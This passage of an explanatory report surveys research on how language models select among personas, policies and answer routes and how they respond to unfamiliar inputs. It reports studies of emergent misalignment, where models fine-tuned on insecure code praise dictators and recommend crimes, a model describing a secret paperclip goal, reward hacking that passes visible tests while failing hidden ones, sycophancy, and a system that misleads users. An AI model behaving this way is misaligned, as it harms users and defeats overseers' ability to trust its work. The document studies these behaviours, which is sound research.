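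The team copied the last-token activations from the donor run into the original run, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The donor question is about the second group, so a model that uses position will answer "jam", the item in the second group of the original prompt. A model that uses the lexical route looks for Ann in the original prompt and answers "ale", and one that uses the reflexive route follows the pointer to "pie".

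In Gemma-2 2B with 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest were items from groups close to the indicated position. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive routes there. The reflexive route had more influence when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical route when it came last. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

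Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the routes in a formula that gives a score to the item in each group i:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex × [i = i_L] + w_ref × [i = i_R]

The positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R, and the weights w_lex and w_ref depend on where those groups are in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ also depends on the position. If σ is 1, its height is 0.40 at i_P and 0.24 at the next group, so position identifies the group clearly. If σ is 4, the heights are 0.100 and 0.097, so position hardly distinguishes neighbouring groups.

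The team fitted the formula to Gemma's output probabilities and measured the match on a scale where 1 means identical. The full formula scored about 0.95, while position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Position alone had worked for very short lists but failed on longer ones, even though the model's task had not changed.

Filler text between the groups also affected the balance between the routes. A small amount changed it little, but as the filler grew toward 10,000 tokens, the lexical route weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models miss information in the middle of a long input.

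## Choosing among personas and policies

A language model can write as a patient tutor, a sarcastic forum user or the villain of a novel. Its choice of persona determines how it behaves over many tasks, whereas choosing between a prompt and stored knowledge determines only one answer. Developers influence the choice of persona when they train a model further, sometimes without knowing which pattern of behaviour they are favouring.

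### Personas, policies, features and goals

A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a language model can express across tasks. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, also require it to fit a brief description in ordinary language, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They measure a persona by the share of answers that a second language model judges to match the description.

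A conditional policy is a way of behaving that depends on the kind of input, such as "answer questions about law and refuse questions about medicine". The same persona can follow several conditional policies, as a teacher may be stern in class and friendly at lunch.

Personas and policies are patterns in a model's behaviour, while features are part of its internal activations. A model might have a feature for malice that can make its answers malicious when highly active. But the same feature could be just as active when the model politely summarises a story about a murderer.

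A goal is an outcome that behaviour tends to bring about, such as reaching the end of a level in CoinRun. A policy, such as refusing every medical question, need not serve any goal. Two personas can share a goal, such as a gruff doctor and a gentle one who both want the patient to recover.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which requires it to imitate many kinds of writer. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and by reinforcement learning. On one view, post-training mainly changes which of the learned behaviours the model expresses, rather than the behaviours themselves. Similarly, last-layer retraining keeps an image classifier's features and changes how they are weighted.

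### A mixture of policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, put this idea into a formula. They treat the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives answer y to prompt x. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the model follows policy i, so the weights add up to 1. The adjustable log-weights ηᵢ determine the weights through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (exp(η₁) + exp(η₂) + …).

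Reinforcement learning raises the average reward R̄ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where rᵢ is the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, each log-weight changes at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄)

A policy therefore gains weight if its reward is above the current average. The factor wᵢ makes the weight of a rarely followed policy change slowly, because its answers are seldom sampled and scored.

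Suppose there are two kinds of task, A and B. Policy 1 answers 60% of A questions correctly and refuses all B questions, and policy 2 does the reverse. They start with equal weights, and the developers train only on A, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The policies then earn 0.6 and 0 on average, so R̄ is 0.3. The log-weight of policy 1 changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and that of policy 2 at 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15. The gap between them grows at 0.3, which matches the general formula for two policies, 2w₁w₂(r₁ − r₂) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6.

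The growth slows as policy 2 becomes rare. Solving the equation gives these values, with time in arbitrary units:

| Time | Weight of policy 1 | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.006 |

Accuracy on B falls towards zero because the model stops following policy 2, which could answer B questions. This happens even though training includes no B questions and never alters policy 2.

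Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, unless all the policies earn the same reward, training drives the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum to zero and widens any initial gap between policies that tie for the maximum. For example, suppose two tied policies start with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and a worse policy has the remaining 0.4. By the time the worse policy has fallen to 0.12, the other two have reached about 0.66 and 0.22, so their ratio has risen from 2 to 3. In this model, when two rules earn the same reward in training, as "go to the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead.

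### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a language model that behaves roughly like a mixture of two policies. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, and a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question had the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" at the top, and the questions under the two labels were identical. The team wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, while Bob refuses under A and answers correctly under B. Every answer opens with the character's name, which identifies the policy that produced it.

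The team fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of answers from each character, 1,500 in all, until it began its answers with each name about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions with label A, where the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Afterwards the model almost always answered as Alice, under both labels. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original Gemma model's 0.65, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. When they trained on B instead, the model shifted to answering as Bob, and its accuracy on A fell to 0.

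Accuracy on A did not double, although it does in the formula when a weight goes from 0.5 to 1. The team traced the difference to always taking the model's most probable output, which turns a slight preference for one name into a consistent choice. In preliminary runs where they sampled outputs in proportion to their probabilities, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The mixture formula gives each policy one weight for all inputs. The experiment supports that assumption for this model, because the model's choice of name carried over from one label to the other. The reward did not require this, since a model that answered as Alice under A and as Bob under B would have earned just as much reward in training and been accurate on both.

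The same thing happened when no name appeared in the output. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and answered correctly under A, and the other reasoned in Chinese and answered correctly under B. After reinforcement learning on B alone, the share of A questions on which the model reasoned in Chinese rose from 40% to 95%. Its accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%, less completely than in the main experiment, because the model sometimes switched back to English.

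When the team removed the labels and used two different sets of exam questions as A and B, accuracy on the untrained set again fell to 0. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, accuracy likewise rose from 46.4% to 91.8% on one label and fell from 44.3% to 0 on the other.

These experiments show that training can select among policies, but the team had installed those policies first. The team describes the setup as deliberately simple and artificial, and the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary post-training works this way.

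### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text. Post-training then elicits and refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant's traits largely explain how the finished model behaves. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and describe their own contribution as naming it and gathering the evidence.

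Part of that evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

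Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give the answers in the training data. Suppose a model treats the Assistant as 1% likely to be malicious and 99% likely to be well-meaning. If a malicious programmer would insert a flaw in 50% of answers and a well-meaning one in 5%, one insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.05 = 10. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%, and a second insecure answer raises the probability to about 50%. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, both programmers would write it, so the odds don't change.

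Taken literally, this arithmetic would put the probability of malice close to 1 long before the 6,000th example, yet most of the model's answers remained harmless. One reason may be that a careless programmer would also write insecure code, but would have no particular reason to praise dictators. Another may be that fine-tuning only loosely resembles updating on evidence. Marks and colleagues themselves think a strict version of the comparison is too strong.

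They also describe an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "write as someone from the 19th century would". The model's later answers followed the broad rule. On the compression account, the broad rule may take little extra information to specify because pretraining has already taught the model how such a person writes.

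An explanation based on personas can be too flexible. Much insecure code comes from untrained or hurried programmers, so if the fine-tuned models had become sloppy without becoming malicious, personas could have explained that too. The bird names are better evidence, because old names point to a writer from the past much more clearly than flawed code points to a malicious one. Predictions that researchers make before seeing the results would be better still.

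Other evidence comes from behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have taught. When the Anthropic team began an answer for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about dangerous AI. Because the team supplied the idea of a secret goal, the test is weak evidence about whether the model has one, but it suggests that the model filled in the details from characters in its pretraining text.

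Activation measurements also point to reuse. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually work well on its post-trained version. Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, and it already existed in the pretrained models, where it was associated with helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes decode emotional content as accurately from pretrained models as from instruction-tuned ones, and presents this as support for the persona selection model. But this result doesn't show that post-training selected an existing persona, because it would also fit a model whose post-training had built a new character out of old features.

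Marks and colleagues caution that representations a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones it learns afterwards. If so, current methods would mostly find the reused ones, making the persona selection model look more complete than it is.

### How much do personas explain?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant persona would be enough to predict everything an AI assistant does. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant as an actor plays a part, and it might drop the part in an unfamiliar situation. At the other, the network resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. On an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple routing mechanism that determines which persona the model expresses.

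A router can produce behaviour that no persona intends. Suppose a pretrained model can simulate one person whose knowledge runs to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a liar, or it could switch to the less informed person whenever the Olympics come up, and that person would be telling the truth. The system misleads the user in both cases, but a method that looks for signs of lying in the persona could miss the second.

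They found in one test that the Assistant's preferences can appear outside its own replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation by writing the result of a coin flip. One result would lead to a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model tends to prefer, and the other to a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained version usually gave each result about half the probability.

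The result is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model is still only a text predictor, with the Assistant as its new main character, but it does not settle which of the other views is right. The network might have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits might carry over into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues think none of their observations strongly favors one view over another.

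Models also acquire some representations after pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that under 1% of the features in their setting were specific to the post-trained model. The number of such features is a poor measure of their influence, though, since a single feature for refusing requests could change many answers.

In its shorter account, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how complete the explanation is and whether it will hold for future models. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any persona, though they had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

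### How far a trained behaviour spreads

A behaviour that developers train in one context may stay in that context or spread to others. In April 2026, OpenAI described a case in which training rewarded metaphors about creatures when a prompt asked for a nerdy personality. The chatbot then began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model's default persona, which it expresses when nobody gives it special instructions, influences its behaviour in every context. In their account, training in a context close to the default changes something that all contexts share, whereas training in a more distant context changes something local.

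They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models. Each was a copy of Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B that learned one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's message. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, giving shorter reasoning, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They measured narrowness as follows:

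narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

One Qwen model, for example, learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts, a difference of 16.6 percentage points.

To measure how far each context was from the default, the team ran the original model on 10,000 web texts with each system prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. The persona distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this average and the default prompt's, averaged over a band of layers. It is 0 when the two averages point the same way.

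Greater distance before fine-tuning was associated with narrower generalisation afterwards. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues say that developers can use distance to rank training contexts, but not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

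They then looked for the tokens on which the behaviour depended by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations, one layer at a time, with those of the original model on the same input. Replacing activations at the system prompt tokens weakened the behaviour most in models that had generalised narrowly. Replacing them at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply, which are the same in every conversation, had a larger effect in models that had generalised broadly. The effects were strongest in the middle layers. These results fit the idea of a shared default persona and local ones, although the tokens that mark a reply could carry other information common to all conversations.

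The correlation could also arise because another property of a prompt affects both distance and narrowness, so the team changed the distance directly. They trained Qwen to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would under the default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught it reward hacking under the mentor prompt. The hacking spread completely, with a narrowness of −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step.

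For goblins, the same step lowered narrowness only from 61.9 to 51.3. Aligning the mentor prompt with other characters reduced the distance by different amounts, and the results did not closely match the distances. An "amnesiac" target left the mentor closer to the default than a "competitor" target did, but goblin mentions spread slightly more with the competitor target.

Zhao and colleagues define a persona vector as the average effect of a system prompt on one token's activations, so it also includes whatever else the prompt changes, such as topic or tone. Their main result is that behaviour spreads further when training uses a prompt that has less effect on the model's activations. They used this finding to design a training penalty that protects the default persona.

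### One line across models

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether the rate of a behaviour on the topic used in training predicts its rate on other topics. They fine-tuned five models of different sizes and designs to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. For unsafe advice, they trained on questions about either medicine or extreme sports and tested on topics such as cooking and home repairs. They varied settings such as the amount of data, the learning rate and the length of training.

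The rates followed a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a rate p into z, the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. The relationship is

z_other = α + β × z_training

where α and β depend on the pair of topics. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions has z_other = −0.5, or a rate of 31% on the other topic. At 84% on medical questions, z_other is 0.1 and the rate is 54%.

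For each pair of topics, models from different families fell near the same line. R², the share of variation the line explains, was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main analysis. Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line itself, so they reduced the spread of a behaviour mainly by making the model learn it less well. But fine-tuning only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice.

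Predictions for new models were less accurate. When the team fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. One exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope for medical questions after training on extreme sports was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Unlike unsafe advice, sycophancy occurred at roughly equal rates on trained and untrained topics.

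The linear relationship between the two rates is good evidence that spread is predictable but weak evidence about its cause. A shared persona would explain the relationship, since both rates would rise with the strength of the persona. But Miller and colleagues found the same kind of relationship in 2021 for the accuracy of classifiers, which have no personas.

The straight-line fit doesn't confirm the mixture formula either. If fine-tuning only raised the weight of one fixed unsafe policy, and the rest of the mixture were safe, the rates on two topics would stay in proportion. Suppose the second topic's rate were always 0.6 times the first's. If the first topic's rates were 16%, 50% and 84%, the points would lie on a slight curve after the transformation, but a straight line would still fit them with an R² of 0.99. Telling the curve from a straight line would need accurate rates close to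 0% or 100%, where the curve bends most.

### Selecting a persona or learning a new behaviour

If fine-tuning selects a persona, the model should represent that persona before fine-tuning begins. Removing the representation should prevent the new behaviour, and adding it to a model that has not been fine-tuned should produce the behaviour. Behaviours that fine-tuning did not select should also survive, so that a small cue can bring them back. If the model instead learns something new, at least one of these predictions should fail.

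Nadaf tested the first three predictions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by giving it the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted the main directions of this difference in each of four unrelated subject areas, including code and sports. Directions from different areas overlapped hundreds of times more than random directions would.

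Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The removal result is hard to interpret because the intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A model that doesn't learn this behaviour can't generalise from it, so the 0% may not be due only to removing the persona. The directions also came from a model that had already been post-trained, so it is unclear whether pretraining created them.

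Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for an origin of emergent misalignment in pretraining text. In four open models, fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

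The team searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But text on these subjects was not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of model-written text, was also important. An account that considers only what an example implies about its author's character would not predict this.

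The fine-tuning method can also determine whether a model selects an existing representation or learns a new one. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. They trained one with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, and the other with low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts each layer's change to a few directions. The low-rank model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned model. The low-rank model's activations moved towards a direction associated with misaligned answers, while the other model's moved slightly away from it.

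Drake and Eberstadt explain the persona as a shortcut. Strengthening a "malicious" direction makes insecure code more likely, and when training can change the model only slightly, this is the easiest way to fit the examples. With more freedom to change, the model can learn the coding habit itself and no longer needs the persona. The persona and the habit compete in the same way as scenery and birds, and the amount of change that training allows helps determine the result.

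Strengthening an existing persona doesn't explain every case. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment at a rate of about 24%. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the activations away from the persona direction during that training, the rate rose to about 50%, while steering in random directions left it at or below 24%. If the model had only been strengthening one existing persona, steering away from it should have reduced the misalignment. They suggest that the persona was one part of a more distributed solution. All their experiments used one family of models, and some rest on a single training run.

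Of the four predictions, the one about whether unselected behaviours survive is the least tested, even in the simplest setting. After the initial fine-tuning, Barzdukas and colleagues checked that answers beginning "I am Bob" were correct under label B, but they did not report repeating the check after reinforcement learning had selected Alice. Repeating it would show whether reinforcement learning had changed only the choice of name or had also damaged Bob's policy.

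Some post-training goes beyond selection. Marks and colleagues cite work by Donoway and colleagues in which small pretrained models seemed to gain new abilities when fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles. They also cite work by Guo and colleagues in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data.

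## Inputs unlike anything in training

A network trained on Waterbirds assigns probabilities to "landbird" and "waterbird" even when the photograph shows a bicycle. None of its representations fits the picture, but the network has no output for "neither".

Given an input unlike anything in training, a network may fall back to a default answer, close to the output it would give with no information about the input. Or it may confidently choose an ill-fitting specialist, a feature, rule or sub-network that suits other inputs but responds strongly to this one and determines the output. Testing many unrelated pictures can distinguish the two. If a bird classifier puts the probability of "landbird" near 77% for a bicycle, a teapot and a page of text, it is giving a default answer. If it gives 99% "waterbird" for a bicycle beside a lake and 99% "landbird" for one in a wood, the background feature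 determines the answer.

### Falling back to a default answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs often drift towards one constant value as inputs become less like the training data. This value is close to the single output with the lowest average error on the training set, which is the best a network could do without using the input. The finding differed from the usual view at the time, that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often confidently wrong.

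The best constant guess depends on how training measures error. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure for classifiers, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The best constant guess gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. In the Waterbirds dataset, 3,682 of the 4,795 training images show landbirds, so the guess is 77% landbird and 23% waterbird. Under squared error, the best constant guess is the average label. If the training labels are the ages 20, 30 and 70, that guess is 40.

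Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the activations. Each layer adds biases, which are the same for every input, to its weighted inputs. The trained weights respond mainly to a few directions in activation space, and the activations for unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them. Suppose a unit computes 3h₁ + 1, which depends only on the first activation. A familiar input with h = (2, 0.1) gives 7. An unfamiliar input with h = (0.1, 2), a vector of the same length, gives only 1.3, most of which is the bias. The signal shrinks further in later layers, until the biases largely determine the output. When the team set the activations near the end of the network to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess.

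They tested the pattern on eight datasets of images and text, with three measures of error. To score how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant. Networks that predicted both a value and its variance gave a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero. The evidence from the Amazon reviews dataset is weaker because they kept only the test reviews that the network misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong.

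The pattern also has exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger activations than ordinary digits, and outputs further from the constant. In a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring moved the estimates towards the constant, but speckled noise increased the activations and raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, in which case the noise activated a specialised representation that did not fit the input.

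### Defaults in language models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the default answers that Llama 2 7B gives to unfamiliar questions. They argued that these defaults come from the fine-tuning questions whose answers the pretrained model did not know. The model has no useful associations for such questions, so it can reduce its error on them only by learning what kind of answer they usually have. It then gives that kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

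In one experiment, the correct answers to familiar multiple-choice training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while those to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's probabilities approached 50% for B and 50% for C. In another experiment, researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A control model that received the same number of these labels on randomly chosen questions gave the reply equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

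Rewards had a similar effect. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also earned −3, guessing was better, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained. The fine-tuning data and rewards therefore determine whether the model abstains or invents an answer.

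A default also appears when a language model is simply continuing a text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction, in models from four families, that encodes how common each token was in the training text. They showed that the probability of a token is proportional to

(its frequency)^a × (its fit to the context)

where a is the size of the activation vector's component along that direction, relative to a reference length. Suppose "the" is 100 times as common as "heron". With a = 1, frequency multiplies the odds of "the" over "heron" by 100. With a = 0.5 it multiplies them by 10, and with a = 0 it has no effect.

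Across 200 passages of encyclopedia text, *a* was high at the start and fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high for shuffled tokens and jumped when a passage switched abruptly to a different article. In Llama-3.1-70B it eventually fell below zero, where it favours rare words. Reducing *a* improved a small Llama model's results on a set of mathematics problems, so the direction affects the model's behaviour.

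These tests mostly concern a lack of information rather than an unfamiliar subject, and predicting common words is sensible when the context is uninformative. The mechanism may also differ from the one in image classifiers. Language models rescale the final activations to a roughly standard size before the output layer, so a weaker signal from the context can increase the influence of word frequency on the prediction even if the signal for word frequency has not changed. The results therefore do not show whether the model strengthens its default of predicting common words or whether that default is what remains as the signal from the context weakens.

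In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated a language model's final activations are. One measure is the share of the total squared activation that comes from the largest 10% of values. For one 3 and nine 1s, that share is 9/18 = 50%. The activations became more concentrated with harder mathematics, more answer options, longer prompts and prompts that contradicted stored knowledge. The trend was clear in averages over many inputs but noisy for single ones. On 10,000 mathematics problems, a correlation of about 0.23 would reach the reported statistical significance but explain only 5% of the variation.

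Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch, and it developed less concentrated activations for patterns it had mastered. This supports a link between concentration and familiarity, but not the explanation based on smaller activations, because dividing every activation by ten leaves the measure of concentration unchanged.

### Why a confident choice can hide a poor fit

Many models choose among options by converting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a model has learned two contexts, such as daytime and infrared photographs, and treats them as equally likely in advance. For each context, it computes a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the context would produce this input. If the log-likelihoods are −200 and −205, the probability of the first context is

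e^(−200) / (e^(−200) + e^(−205)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5)) = 99.3%

Log-likelihoods of −2 and −7 would give the same result, because only the difference of 5 matters. If familiar inputs usually score about −20, a score of −200 means that neither context fits. Normalisation discards that information. The mixture of personas also loses it, because its weights add up to 1 whether or not any persona suits the prompt.

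Confidence in a context can even grow as the input fits that context worse. Suppose two equally likely contexts produce measurements around 0 and 1, respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1. The log-likelihood of a measurement x is then x − 0.5 higher under the second context than under the first. At x = 1, the second context has a probability of 62%. At x = 10, nine standard deviations above its mean, it has a probability of 99.99%.

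ReLU networks can behave in the same way. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the output keeps following the same straight line as inputs move farther out. Hein and colleagues showed that this can produce arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Rocha and colleagues also tested a network with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and found that its output diverged on both sides of the training range.

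One remedy is to add a third option for "neither". If a broad background model gave every input a log-likelihood of −150, the first context's probability in the example would fall to about e^(−50), which is practically zero. An input with a log-likelihood of −20 under the right context would still be assigned to it. The background model is hard to choose because it must give familiar inputs a lower likelihood than the right context does, but give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than either context does.

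### Expert routing under shift

In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of specialist is an explicit step. Each of the layers concerned contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them run for each token. The model can then have many more weights without doing much more computation per token. In top-k routing:

1. The router multiplies the token's activation vector by a weight matrix to get one score for each expert.
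2. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. It keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, and in many models rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 again.
4. The chosen experts run, and the layer adds their outputs together, each multiplied by its probability.

For example, four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With k = 2, the first two experts run, and their rescaled weights are 73% and 27%. Subtracting 20 from every score doesn't change the probabilities, so they can't show that no expert fits. If an unfamiliar token's activations were a tenth as large, the scores would be 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The probabilities would be almost equal, but two experts would still run.

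Routing tokens to the wrong experts can greatly increase a model's loss. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, replaced each token's top experts with experts from the middle of the router's ranking. The average loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249, so the typical probability given to the correct next token fell from about 4% to 0.07%. A real router under distribution shift would probably make milder mistakes.

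Their training method aims to make misrouting less harmful. It treats each expert as a group, much as group DRO does with types of image, and gives extra weight to errors on tokens handled by experts with high loss. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 0.6625 to 0.6767. The harm from misrouting fell only slightly, and forced misrouting still multiplied the loss by 2.22. On 60,000 examples from benchmarks outside the training data, average loss was 0.2% higher than with standard training, although it varied less between experts. The method improved general performance slightly, but there is little evidence that it helps under shift.

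Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, left the model unchanged and corrected its routing at run time. They first ran it on a reference set with known answers. For each token, they adjusted the router's scores to make the correct next token more probable, then stored the adjusted scores with the router's input. When a new token arrives, the system finds the most similar stored input and blends the two sets of scores:

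final scores = (1 − s) × router's scores + s × stored scores

The score s measures similarity, from 0 for an input unlike anything stored to 1 for an exact match. Unlike the router's probabilities, s depends on how well the best match fits. But when nothing fits, the system goes back to the original router.

The retrieval method raised average accuracy over six benchmarks only slightly, from 26.82% to 27.53% in OLMoE, from 43.27% to 43.88% in GPT-OSS and from 52.93% to 53.66% in Qwen3. Fine-tuning only the router on the same reference data lowered accuracy in all three models. Fine-tuning with small trainable additions throughout the model raised Qwen3's accuracy to 56.44%, a much larger gain than the retrieval method produced.

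Lyu and colleagues then sorted OLMoE's test questions by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | High perplexity | Middle | Low perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +6.15 | +2.99 | −1.52 |
| USMLE (medical exams) | +6.32 | +1.41 | −1.13 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | +6.04 | +1.13 | +0.56 |
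| MMLU (general knowledge) | +2.07 | +1.15 | −0.13 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many fields) | +0.17 | +0.65 | −0.06 |

The larger gains at high perplexity suggest that the original router works worst on unfamiliar text, though high perplexity can also mean that a question is simply hard. The overall GPQA gain was not statistically significant. The gains in the MedMCQA row average 2.6 points, but the overall gain on that benchmark was 1.4, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong. The method also needs labelled examples similar to the new inputs, which developers often lack when a shift is unexpected.

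A third approach runs more experts when the router is unsure. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, applied it to small experts added during fine-tuning. Their system admits experts, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it would admit two experts for the first set of scores in the example above and all four for the nearly equal set. If the admitted experts' outputs disagree, the system can admit up to two more.

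This helps when an unfamiliar input makes the router's probabilities nearly equal, but not when it makes them sharply peaked. If the router gave 99% probability to an expert poorly suited to the input, that expert would run alone, with no other expert's output to compare against.

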